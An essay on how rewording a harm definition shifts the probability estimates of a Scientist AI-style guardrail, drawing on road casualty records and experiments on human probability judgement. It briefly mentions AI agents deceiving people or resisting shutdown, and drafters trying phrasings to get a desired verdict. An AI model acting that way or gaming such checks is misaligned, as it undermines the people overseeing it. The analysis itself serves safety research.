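# How the wording of a harm definition changes an AI's estimate of the harm's probability

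## Harm estimates and the sentence that defines the harm

In some proposed AI safety systems, a predictor estimates the probability that an AI's answer or action will lead to harm before the AI gives the answer or takes the action. A guardrail blocks the answer or action if the estimate is too high. The predictor needs a definition of harm, which can be a sentence in ordinary language. The wording of that sentence affects the estimate, so it can change what the guardrail blocks.

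Suppose a man asks how to fell a dead ten-metre tree in his garden, alone, with a rented chainsaw, and the guardrail blocks any answer whose probability of harm exceeds 1%. If its designers defined harm as "someone is injured", the predictor might return 3%, and the guardrail would block the answer. Adding one word to the definition, so that it reads "someone is seriously injured", might lower the estimate for the same answer to 0.4%, and the man would get his instructions. These figures are invented, but the situation is plausible.

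The harm predicate is the sentence or phrase that defines the harm. The harm event, written H, is the set of possible outcomes that fit the predicate. For "someone is injured", H includes every outcome in which anybody is injured, from a cut thumb to a crushed leg. The threshold is the harm estimate at which the guardrail blocks or withholds.

### The Scientist AI

Wording matters most for a proposal called the Scientist AI, because it relies so heavily on probabilities attached to sentences. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has developed the idea with changing groups of co-authors. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) worry that AI agents, which pursue goals, might deceive people or resist being switched off along the way. They propose a system that only explains and predicts. Its world model generates causal theories that would account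 for the available data. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true given those theories. The system keeps no memory between queries, and its designers try to exclude from its training anything that would give it goals of its own.

LawZero, the Montreal organisation that Bengio launched to build the Scientist AI, announced in September a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). It expects the system to examine the actions and responses of other AI systems and block those that may cause harm. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could build this type of guardrail before the full system is finished, by fine-tuning existing large language models to estimate the probability of harm.

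An ordinary language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and "someone gets hurt" may be a more common string than "a person sustains an injury" for reasons unrelated to how often injuries happen. Bengio and colleagues want a predictor that estimates the probability of the event, separately from the probability that anyone would describe it in those words. A predictor that fully achieved this would give two descriptions of the same event the same probability.

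It is less settled how a predictor would come to give paraphrases of a harm definition the same probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed version of such a predictor, in which every valid statement in natural language has its own true-or-false variable. Two paraphrases are therefore two variables, and the predictor has to learn that they are true in the same circumstances. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn this from the data, where paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements all constrain what a sentence can mean. They also rewrite the training text so that a claim in a book is recorded as the fact that its author made the claim, and the predictor still has to estimate whether the claim is true. But they concede that in practice the predictor will never represent an exactly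 consistent probability distribution over all these statements. Experiments are needed to find out how inconsistent it would be and whether the inconsistencies would affect the statements that define harms.

### Two rules for deciding

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio reduces the guardrail to checking whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm and rejecting it if so. To build a working guardrail, designers have to specify which harm they mean and what probability of it is too high.

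The 2025 rule is the one in the chainsaw example. The guardrail estimates the probability that an answer or action leads to harm, allowing for more than one plausible reading of the safety rule, and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule, in which harm is again a yes-or-no event that someone may have specified in natural language. If several theories of the world fit the evidence equally well and one is right, but nobody knows which, then anyone who wants a guarantee should use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. Real theories differ in how well the data support them, so the method looks for a theory that is both pessimistic and plausible, and uses its estimate as an upper bound on the risk.

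The 2026 rule compares two estimates. One is the probability of H if the system releases its answer, the other the probability of H if it stays silent. The guardrail withholds the answer when

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α

where Q stands for the predictor's estimate in the given context, α is the threshold, and logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 1% has about −4.6 and 0.1% about −6.9. The scale suits rare harms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is only 0.3 percentage points, but it quadruples the odds, and log-odds register the quadrupling.

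To apply this rule to the man with the tree, one needs to know what he would do without an answer. Say he would spend the afternoon taking off branches with a handsaw, which produces plenty of cuts and very few grave injuries. With invented figures again, and α set at 1:

| Harm predicate | Probability if withheld | Probability if released | 2025 rule, threshold 1% | Rise in log-odds | 2026 rule, α = 1 |
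|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "someone is injured" | 2% | 3% | block | 0.42 | release |
| "someone is seriously injured" | 0.1% | 0.4% | release | 1.39 | withhold |

The two rules disagree about both predicates. A narrower predicate can only make a correctly informed guardrail more permissive under the 2025 rule, since serious injuries are a subset of injuries and cannot be more probable. It may make the guardrail stricter under the 2026 rule. The handsaw already accounts for most of the minor injuries, so the answer adds little to the odds of any injury but multiplies the odds of a serious one. A designer who adds "seriously" to let more requests through could therefore cause the guardrail to block more of them.

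Subtracting one estimate from the other in log-odds removes any error from wording that raises both by the same amount, whereas under the 2025 rule the whole error would affect the decision. The subtraction helps only to the extent that wording distorts the two estimates equally. It can also miss an increase in risk, because Bengio and colleagues avoid infinite log-odds by replacing any probability below a fixed floor with the floor itself. If a predicate is so narrow that both estimates fall below the floor, the calculated rise in log-odds is zero, even if the answer has made the harm many times more likely.

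The 2026 rule also treats not answering as the safe option, which is plainly wrong when someone asks how to stop heavy bleeding. The paper acknowledges that cases where withholding an answer carries its own risk need a separate analysis.

### Who chooses H

Bengio and colleagues regard the definition of harm, H, as a normative decision that people should make. They let designers write H in natural language, and they state their results for whatever H the designers supply. Their examples show that the meaning of H can depend heavily on a few words. In one, H is the event that the system has "meaningfully" reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. In another, H is the event that wealth, computing power or political influence has become concentrated in a single actor beyond a specified threshold. In a third, H is a "severe" harm to some number of initially healthy users of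 a mental health chatbot. Without the word "severe", H would be a much more common event.

The 2026 paper leaves open whether the designers have chosen the right H. It suggests that writing a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a capable system's search for ways around it, would arguably amount to solving the whole alignment problem. It offers some reassurance that H need not be perfect, since H affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is reasonable as far as the predictor's honesty is concerned, because a badly chosen H does not make its beliefs about the world less accurate. It is less reassuring to anyone relying on the guardrail, whose verdicts all depend on H. The choice of H is also not completely separate from the predictor's training, which the paper requires to give some minimum weight to the harm questions the guardrail will ask. If designers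 rewrite H after training, the new questions may be ones that training covered only thinly.

The choice of H also affects whether the safety argument applies. The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a system-wide limit. That chance should be small when H is hard to bring about, because a predictor would then have to underestimate harm many times in a coordinated way. For the chatbot, Bengio and colleagues imagine 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If one comparable predictor in a hundred made an error at any given turn, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. If H is instead "a reply upsets a user" or "someone is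 injured", one mistaken estimate is enough to bring it about, and the argument from coordination no longer applies. Many of the everyday harms that a company might want a guardrail to prevent are of this sort, and preventing them depends on the accuracy of single estimates.

### Two kinds of rewording

The 2026 paper uses the letter H both for an expression in its language of statements and for the event that expression describes. This is convenient in a proof, but the two must be kept separate to see the effect of wording. Two harm predicates define the same event if every possible outcome satisfies both or neither.

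A same-event rewording changes the wording of a harm definition but not the event it describes. For example, "someone is injured" might become "at least one person is injured", or be translated into French. The probability should stay the same, so a change in the AI's estimate is an error. A guardrail with this fault would treat the same request differently depending on how the drafter phrased the definition, and someone with an interest in the outcome could try different phrasings until one produced the verdict they wanted.

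An event-changing rewording makes the definition refer to a different harm event. Often it adds a severity qualifier, a word such as "serious" or "violent" that limits the event to its graver cases, but it may also extend the time limit or add another kind of victim. The probability usually should change as a result, and the failure is an estimate that stays the same or moves in the wrong direction. Designers might narrow a definition after complaints about needless refusals and find that the refusals continue, or broaden it after an accident and wrongly believe they have closed a safety gap.

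The two kinds of rewording are not always easy to tell apart. "Hurt" can mean "injured," but it can also refer to hurt feelings. If an estimate changes when one word replaces the other, the predictor may be responding to a real difference in meaning, and it would be unfair to count the change as an error. Judging an estimate after an event-changing rewording requires knowing how much it should have changed. When one event includes the other, as injury includes serious injury, probability theory determines the direction of the change, but its size depends on facts about the world.

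Bengio and colleagues recommend that anyone who builds their predictor should test it with paraphrases, translations and minimal pairs, which are pairs of test questions that differ only in the word or phrase under study. They report no such tests, so for now the evidence has to come from other research. Psychologists have studied how people's judgements of probability change with the description of an event, and the wording of questions has also varied in some surveys and expert forecasts. Computer scientists have asked language models about the same event in different words and about broader and narrower events. They have also changed the definition of harm given to safety classifiers to see whether the verdicts change accordingly. Much of this work is related to harm estimation but doesn't test it directly. The typical task is to estimate the probability of an ordinary event, or to give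 a yes-or-no verdict on whether a text breaks a rule, whereas a guardrail has to estimate the probability that releasing a particular answer will lead to a particular harm. The results on language models are most relevant to the short-term guardrails that developers would make by fine-tuning such models. They are weaker evidence about the full Scientist AI, which its designers do not intend to build from a pre-trained language model.

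## How far the estimate should move

Some errors caused by wording can be detected without data on how often a harm happens, because the rules of probability constrain how the estimates for different descriptions relate to each other. A set of estimates that obeys these rules is called coherent.

Write A for the event that someone is injured and S for the event that someone is seriously injured, in both cases after the same answer and within the same period. A same-event rewording must leave either estimate where it was. A contains S, which makes them nested events, so P(S) cannot exceed P(A). The exact relation is

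P(S) = P(A) × P(S | A)

where P(S | A) is the probability that someone is seriously injured, given that someone is injured. Call it the serious share. If the probability of an injury is 2% and one injury in ten would be serious, adding "seriously" to the harm predicate should bring the estimate down to 0.2%. For a person working without a harness thirty metres up, nearly every injury would be serious, and the same word should hardly move the estimate. An estimate that stays put after an event-changing rewording is therefore suspicious, but it can be right.

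Multiplying a small probability by a share s lowers its log-odds by about −ln s, whatever its starting value. A serious share of one in ten lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, and a share of one in two lowers them by about 0.7.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, include these rules among ten that they use to test AI forecasters, and they justify them with an argument about betting. Suppose a predictor bought and sold bets at its own probabilities, with a bet that pays a dollar if someone is injured priced at 2 cents and the same bet on serious injury priced at 3 cents. A trader could buy the first and sell the second, gaining a cent. If nobody is injured, neither bet pays out. If someone is seriously injured, the two payouts cancel, and if the injury is minor, the trader gains another dollar. The trader profits in every case, so the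 two prices cannot both be right, whatever the facts about injuries. A guardrail's probabilities can be inconsistent in the same way, even though nobody will bet against them.

Coherence is a weak standard, because estimates can follow all of these rules and still be badly wrong. For example, a predictor would be coherent if it put the chance of injury from reading a sonnet at 40% and the chance of serious injury at 4%.

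Real forecasters also give slightly different answers each time, so Paleka and colleagues measure how large a violation is. Their score is the profit that a trader could guarantee under a particular betting scheme, and they count a violation when it reaches 0.01, which is about what a forecaster scores for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. Applied to two paraphrases with estimates p and q, the score works out as

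−2 ln(√(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)))

For estimates of 0.5% and 2%, the measured inconsistency is about 0.005, which is within the tolerance. Yet one estimate is four times the other, and they fall on opposite sides of a 1% threshold. The tolerance is better suited to questions about elections than to rare harms. Anyone testing a guardrail would do better to check the gap in log-odds, 1.4 in this case, and whether the verdict changes.

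### Vague and overlapping definitions

The rules apply to events, and a vague predicate may not make clear which event it describes. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to allow for several readings of a harm definition. Suppose "seriously injured" might mean "admitted to hospital", with a probability of 0.05%, or "left with a broken bone or worse", with a probability of 0.2%. A predictor that gave the two readings equal weight should return 0.125%. If the designers then added a note saying which reading they meant, the estimate should move to the figure for that reading, even though they thought they were only clarifying the wording.

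Bengio and colleagues see a safety benefit in this, because a reading under which the answer is hazardous makes the guardrail more likely to withhold it. The effect may be small, since a hazardous reading adds little to the estimate if the predictor assigns that reading a low probability.

Changing "crime" to "violent crime" should not raise the estimate, because every violent crime is a crime. Other rewordings replace one event with another that only partly overlaps it, as when "violent crime" becomes "serious crime". A large fraud may be serious without being violent, and a shove in a queue may be violent without being serious. Coherence then sets only loose limits. For example, the probability of a crime that is both violent and serious cannot exceed either estimate. Whether the estimate should rise or fall depends on which crimes the answer makes more likely.

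### One answer under both guardrail rules

As the chainsaw example showed, a lower estimate does not always make the guardrail more lenient. A second example helps show when a severity qualifier makes it stricter. Suppose an answer raises the probability of any injury from 0.0200 to 0.0215 and the probability of a serious injury from 0.0005 to 0.0015. The 2025 rule's absolute threshold is 0.01, and the 2026 rule's log-odds threshold, α, is 0.5.

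| | "someone is injured" | "someone is seriously injured" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if withheld | 0.0200 | 0.0005 |
| Probability if released | 0.0215 | 0.0015 |
| Absolute threshold of 0.01 | block | release |
| Rise in log-odds | 0.07 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds threshold of 0.5 | release | withhold |

When the definition says "injured", the absolute rule blocks the answer mostly because of injuries that would have happened anyway. The probability was already twice the threshold without the answer, so if the estimate counts every injury in the period, the rule would also have blocked an answer that had no effect on injuries. When the definition says "seriously injured", the estimate falls to 0.0015, well under the threshold, and the rule allows the answer.

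The answer increases the probability of any injury by only 7.5% but triples the probability of a serious one, and this difference matters under the log-odds rule. The answer adds 0.0015 to the first probability and 0.0010 to the second, so two thirds of the additional risk is of serious injury. Adding 0.0010 to a background probability of 0.0005 raises the log-odds by 1.10, whereas adding it to 0.0200 would raise them by only 0.05. The verdict therefore depends on the background probability, which is higher for a broader predicate, even though Bengio and colleagues point out that their framework needs no assumption about what that probability is.

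For rare harms there is a simple formula for what the severity qualifier does under the log-odds rule:

rise for serious injury ≈ rise for any injury + ln(serious share if released / serious share if withheld)

In the example, the share of injuries that are serious rises from 2.5% to 7.0%. The logarithm of that ratio is 1.03, and adding the 0.07 for any injury gives 1.10. Adding "seriously" to the definition makes this guardrail stricter when the answer makes injuries more serious on average, and more permissive when it makes them less serious. For example, instructions for carving a pumpkin might raise the chance of any injury from 1% to 2%, with nearly all of the increase coming from nicked fingers, and the chance of a serious injury from 0.05% to 0.06%. The log-odds then rise by 0.70 for any injury and 0.18 for a serious one. With α at 0.5, the guardrail withholds the instructions if the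 definition covers any injury, but releases them if it covers only serious injuries.

The narrower definition can be more or less permissive than the broader one, and under the log-odds rule the designers cannot tell which without knowing how the answer changes the mix of injuries.

The formula also reveals an error that the rule for nested events would miss. A predictor might learn to always estimate the probability of serious injury as a tenth of its estimate for any injury. Its estimates would always be in the right order, but it would use the same serious share whether or not the guardrail releases the answer. It would therefore calculate a rise of about 0.07 for both predicates, and the guardrail would release an answer that triples the risk of serious injury. To catch this error, a tester has to vary the situation as well as the wording and check that the serious share changes when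 it should.

### Serious shares on British roads

Road casualty records show roughly how large these shares are and how much they vary. The police in Great Britain classify each person hurt in a reported collision as killed, seriously injured or slightly injured. TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation, gives the government's final figure for 2025 as 127,883 casualties, of whom 29,918 were killed or seriously injured, including 1,538 who were killed. The other 97,965, or 77%, were slightly injured.

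For a casualty picked at random, narrowing the definition from "injured or killed" multiplies the probability by 0.23 if the new definition is "killed or seriously injured", and by 0.012 if it is "killed". Police don't count a person who dies as seriously injured, so a definition that copied their category of serious injury would leave out deaths.

The share varies considerably by type of road user. The percentages below come from adding up the injury types in the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain* (2025), which covers 2024 and excludes London's Metropolitan Police from this breakdown. "Very serious" injuries include a broken neck and internal injuries.

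| Casualties in 2024 | Killed | Killed or very seriously injured | Killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 1.1% | 4.7% | 18% |
| Pedal cyclists | 0.8% | 5.8% | 30% |
| Pedestrians | 2.5% | 7.4% | 34% |
| Motorcyclists | 3.0% | 10.4% | 46% |

A predictor that applied the national figure of 23% to everyone would estimate the share for motorcyclists at half its recorded value and overestimate the share for car occupants by nearly 30%. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from minor injuries. Whiplash or neck pain is the worst injury for 36% of car occupants in these records, but only 6% of motorcyclists.

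The contexts also have no single ranking by injury severity. Cyclists in the records are more likely than car occupants to have a serious injury but less likely to have died. Changing "seriously injured or worse" to "killed" should therefore lower an estimate by a factor of about 37 for cyclists and about 16 for car occupants.

These shares also show that narrowing the definition without changing an absolute threshold makes the guardrail more tolerant, by a different factor for each group. For a car occupant, a 1% limit on death or serious injury lets through the same answers as a limit of about 5.5% on any injury. For a motorcyclist, the equivalent limit on any injury is about 2.2%. Designers might not notice this change if they believe they have only excluded bruises.

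These figures are an imperfect reference for P(S | A) because they count people, whereas "someone is seriously injured" describes an incident in which several people may be hurt. If two car occupants were hurt and each had an independent 18% chance of serious injury or death, the chance that at least one was seriously injured or killed would be 33%. The records are also incomplete. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2018), a household survey put annual non-fatal road injuries at around 590,000 in 2013–2017, while the police recorded 170,993 casualties of all kinds in 2017. The survey may overcount because respondents decide for themselves what counts as an injury. But slight injuries are the most likely to go unreported, so the serious share of all injuries is probably lower than in the police records.

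### When police forces changed how they recorded "serious"

An official category can keep its name while the cases it covers change. British police officers used to decide for themselves whether an injury was serious, using an agreed definition. From 2012, and in large numbers from late 2015, forces switched to software that derives the severity from the injuries an officer picks from a list. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* lists a broken arm or a deep cut as serious, and whiplash, sprains and bruises as slight.

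Because some forces switched and others did not, the recorded numbers of serious injuries allow a comparison. They come from the department's 2018 publication, which groups forces by the system they used in 2017:

| Police forces | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, which switched in late 2016 | 1,916 | 2,338 | 3,688 |
| Forces using a shared system called CRASH, most of which switched in late 2015 or early 2016 | 7,953 | 9,526 | 9,516 |
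| Forces still relying on officers' judgement | 12,275 | 12,237 | 11,627 |

Police forces using CRASH recorded 20% more serious injuries in 2016 than in 2015. Their total casualties fell a little and their slight injuries fell by about 2,200, as one would expect if officers had moved cases from slight to serious. In London, recorded serious injuries rose 58% between 2016 and 2017, nearly all of it because of the way the police recorded injuries. Transport for London's *Casualties in Greater London during 2017* (2018) puts the rise at about 1% after allowing for the new system and for the introduction of online reporting by the public.

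The effect was much smaller in the national total. The Department for Transport cites an early analysis suggesting that the switch added between 5% and 15% to the serious injuries recorded across Great Britain, when many forces had not yet switched. The effect also depended on how each force had classified injuries before. Durham's figures stayed fairly stable, which the force attributed to its old method being very similar to the new one. The statisticians' model implies that officers in Gloucestershire may already have been classing more injuries as serious than officers elsewhere. So two forces could have shared a written definition of "serious" for years and meant different things by the word.

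The Department for Transport's *Update to severity adjustments methodology* describes the model that government statisticians built to make the years comparable. It is a logistic regression, a standard method for modelling log-odds, and it estimates the probability that a casualty counts as serious from the type of road user, the weather, the police force, whether an officer attended and which recording system was in use. This is close to what a harm predictor has to do, because the model estimates P(S | A) separately for each context and each meaning of "serious". The department attributes much of the remaining uncertainty to "hidden differences in the meanings of 'serious'" between the forces that had not switched.

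The correction matters most for trends. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2019) gives 25,511 recorded serious injuries for 2018 and an adjusted figure of 28,122, which estimates what the police would have recorded if every force had used the new method. The adjustment moves 2,611 injuries from slight to serious and leaves the total of 160,597 casualties unchanged. Between 2008 and 2018 recorded serious injuries fell by 2% and adjusted ones by 20%, so the recorded figures omit most of the decline.

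The adjusted figures also depend on modelling choices. The Welsh Government's *Chief statistician's update* (2026) explains that two of the four Welsh forces have switched to the new recording method so far. The government's statisticians tried the model on data from the whole of Great Britain and on Welsh data alone, and the Welsh data gave consistently higher estimates of serious injuries. They chose the British version because they had too little Welsh data from the new method.

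Under another definition, based on hospital records, an injury is clinically serious if doctors' diagnosis codes convert to a score of three or more on a six-point scale. The Department for Transport found fewer such cases than police-recorded serious injuries in England in every year from 1999 to 2016, partly because the police category includes severe cuts that do not require hospital admission. Police-recorded serious injuries also fell steadily from 1999 to 2010, while the hospital estimate stayed broadly level.

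For a harm predictor, this reverses a same-event rewording, because the word stays the same while the event changes. British police reports in the training data would use "serious" in at least two senses, and the older sense would vary from force to force. If a harm predicate contains only the words "seriously injured", the estimate depends on how much weight the predictor gives each sense, and the difference can change a verdict. Suppose the estimate was 0.8% under the old Metropolitan Police usage. If the new usage classified 58% more injuries as serious, the estimate for the same risk would be about 1.3%, which is above a 1% threshold.

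### What the records leave out

Police and hospital records can show how much a definition matters once people have been hurt, but not how much harm an AI's answer causes. The road figures cover only people who are already casualties, so they don't measure the probability that a particular user will become one. They also don't compare users who received an answer with similar users who did not.

The missing comparison matters more for the log-odds rule. For someone who asks how to ride a motorcycle, the records suggest a rough background share, with close to half of reported casualties being serious or fatal. The verdict depends on whether the answer would change that share, for instance because a rider who has read about cornering takes bends faster, and casualty tables don't show this.

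An experiment could supply it in principle. To detect a rise in serious injuries from 0.0005 to 0.0015, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of finding a real effect, researchers would need roughly 16,000 people in each of two groups, one with the answer and one without. They would also have to give thousands of people an answer they suspected of tripling the risk of serious injury, and the result would apply only to that type of answer.

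In a more modest test that needs only the data in the records, testers could describe a reported casualty to the predictor, vary only the type of road user, and see whether its estimate of the share of such casualties that are serious moves from about 18% for car occupants to about 46% for motorcyclists. A predictor that applies a fixed discount for "serious" would fail. Passing would show that the predictor interprets a severity qualifier according to context, though it might still misjudge what an answer adds.

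## Experiments on human probability judgement

A serious injury cannot be more probable than an injury, but people often judge a narrower event to be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, because their experiments usually compare a conjunction, "A and B", with "A" alone. People also give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. The patterns in these errors suggest which kinds of rewording are most worth testing in a harm predicate.

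### Narrower events that seem more probable

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She is 31, single and outspoken, and at university she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone got the order right. They concluded that people had been judging how well each statement matched the description of Linda.

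A detail can also raise an estimate by supplying a motive. In another of their experiments, students read about a married importer with a conviction for smuggling, now under investigation, and ranked four possible police conclusions by probability. One group's list included that he had killed an employee, and the other group's version of that item added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The second event is narrower, because he could have killed an employee for other reasons, but it ranked higher on average (2.90 against 3.17, where 1 is the most probable). Half of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than drug addiction, another item on the list, compared with 23% of those who did not.

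One experiment resembles changing "crime" to "violent crime" in a harm definition. People who read about a policeman prone to violence thought it more likely that he was involved in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was involved in the heroin trade. The assault does not explain his involvement in the trade, but it fits the description of him as violent.

The forecasting questions are the most similar to harm estimation because they ask for the probability of a rare future event. Tversky and Kahneman gave them to 245 students and to 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw only one version of a question and chose from nine probability categories, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The estimates below are geometric means.

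| Respondents | Broader event in 1983 | Narrower event in 1983 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% | +0.35 |
| Forecasters | The USA and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and they suspend relations: 0.47% | +1.21 |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% | +0.49 |

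All three changes should have been negative or zero. A guardrail that used the forecasters' estimates with a threshold of 0.3% would have allowed both of their broader events and blocked the narrower ones. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate of both occurring.

Another experiment about Linda compared two wordings of the same event. One group rated how likely she was to be a bank teller, and another rated how likely she was to be a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The added words exclude nobody, but the second group's average rating was 3.9 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.3 for the first. Adding a similar phrase to clarify the scope of a harm definition might unintentionally change the estimate.

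People can also make errors when an event is broadened. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of its parts. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews an experiment in which people put the probability that Linda is a feminist at 83% on average, and the probability that she is a feminist or a bank teller at 60%. If a predictor made the same mistake, designers who extended "someone is injured" to "someone is injured or property is damaged" could make the guardrail more permissive.

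People do much better when two events lie on one obvious scale. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best mile was 4:06, and nobody ranked a mile under 4 minutes as more likely than a mile under 4:06. "Injured" and "seriously injured" are more like these running times than like the two statements about Linda. "Violent" seems a riskier qualifier, because it can match a stereotype of the person making the request. The students also saw both times together, whereas a guardrail may use a single predicate, with nothing to compare it with.

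The share of people who commit the conjunction fallacy depends heavily on the experimental method. When practising physicians ranked symptoms, an average of 91% made the error. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made it on a rating-scale version of the Linda problem. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) argues that the highest rates are artificial, citing later experiments with bets or more explicit options in which 10% to 50% of people erred.

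The error also depends on how likely the added detail seems. In data that Busemeyer and colleagues review, people who gave two events average probabilities of 77% and 23% put the chance of both at 38%, which is higher than their estimate for the less likely event alone. When both events seemed unlikely, at 28% and 19%, the average estimate for the pair was 18%, which is lower than the estimate for either event. Narrowing a harm definition may therefore carry the most risk of error when the context makes the qualifier seem very likely, as a history of violence does for "violent".

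### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of one event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description A has a support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

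Unpacking a description, by listing some of the ways in which the event can happen, tends to raise its support. It may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write the assumption as

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ do not overlap and together make up H.

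The man felling the dead tree can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If "nobody is injured" has a support of 98 and "someone is injured" has a support of 2, the judged probability of injury is 2%. If the designers rewrite the predicate as "someone is injured by the saw, by the falling tree or in any other way" and its support rises to 3, the estimate for the same event becomes 3/101, or about 3%. Unpacking the safe outcome lowers the estimate. If a list of ways the job could go well raised the support for "nobody is injured" from 98 to 147, the original 2% would fall to about 1.3%.

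In this theory the odds of A are s(A)/s(B), so multiplying the support for a harm by 1.5 adds about 0.41 to its log-odds. If unpacking multiplied the support by the same factor whether or not the guardrail released the answer, the subtraction in the 2026 rule would cancel the error.

Koehler and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the factor would stay the same. They told 115 people that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a particular course, then asked for the probability of each major. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to more for all but seven people. The excess was larger for courses typical of social science students, such as statistics, than for courses such as modern physics. Evidence that favoured all four majors raised all four estimates, because people gave less weight to the majors they weren't being asked about.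 Similarly, instructions for using a chainsaw are evidence for several kinds of injury. If harm estimates follow the same pattern, the wording error would be larger when the guardrail releases the answer, and subtraction would not remove all of it.

Experiments on unpacking are older than the theory. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Other people saw the diagram with several branches missing. They should have added the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they assigned most of it to the other branches they could see. Car mechanics made the same mistake. A harm predicate that names a few dangers and ends with "or any other serious harm" has a similar last branch, and a human judge would probably give it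 too little weight.

*Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson et al., 1993) reports that wording changed how much people said they would pay for insurance. People offered more for insurance that covered hospitalization for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered it for any reason. They also offered more to insure a flight against death from terrorism than against death from any cause, which includes terrorism. These results are prices rather than probability estimates, so some of the difference may come from dread of terrorism, even among people who know it is rare.

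### Lists that lower the estimate

The assumption that unpacking never lowers support has not held up well. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested it on 162 students. One of their questions concerned Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Some students saw only that description. Others read "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Tarantulas are typical of the pets a child might hate, and horses are not. Across the questions in the analysis, the average estimates were:

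| Description of the event | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Typical example | 57.3% |
| Untypical example | 44.6% |
| No example, after studying a word list containing the untypical one | 55.0% |

Typical examples made almost no difference to the estimate, but atypical ones lowered it by nearly 12 points. The last row shows that merely having horses in mind did not lower the estimate, so the example had to be part of the question to lower it.

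In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". They think that people interpret a category by thinking of its typical members, and that an atypical example in the question makes people think of that example instead. If so, an atypical example that is itself a probable way for the event to happen should raise the estimate, and they found that it did.

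A lawyer might add unusual cases to a harm definition so that nobody can claim they fall outside it, but this could lower a predictor's estimate if the predictor behaved like these students. For a man with a chainsaw, "someone suffers frostbite, an electric shock or any other injury" could get a lower estimate than "someone is injured". *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, by Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, reports four experiments with 1,115 participants, in which varied examples led to higher estimates overall than similar ones. *Unpacking Unpacking*, by Redden and Frederick (2011), reports six studies in which extra detail could make an event seem less likely, particularly if people would have thought of the details anyway. Redden and Frederick attribute this to the longer description being harder to process.

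Some people may also have taken the examples as a hint about what the question meant. If they read "horses or some other types of pets" as meaning only large farm animals, they were answering a different question, and a lower estimate was reasonable. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tried to prevent this by stating the alternative, "as opposed to loving all pets", every time. Designers could likewise state what counts as no harm.

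### Whether a worse outcome seems more likely

Adding a word like "seriously" to a harm definition narrows the event, which should lower the estimate of its probability, but it also makes the event worse. If people judge outcomes to be more likely just because they are worse, the word would also raise the estimate.

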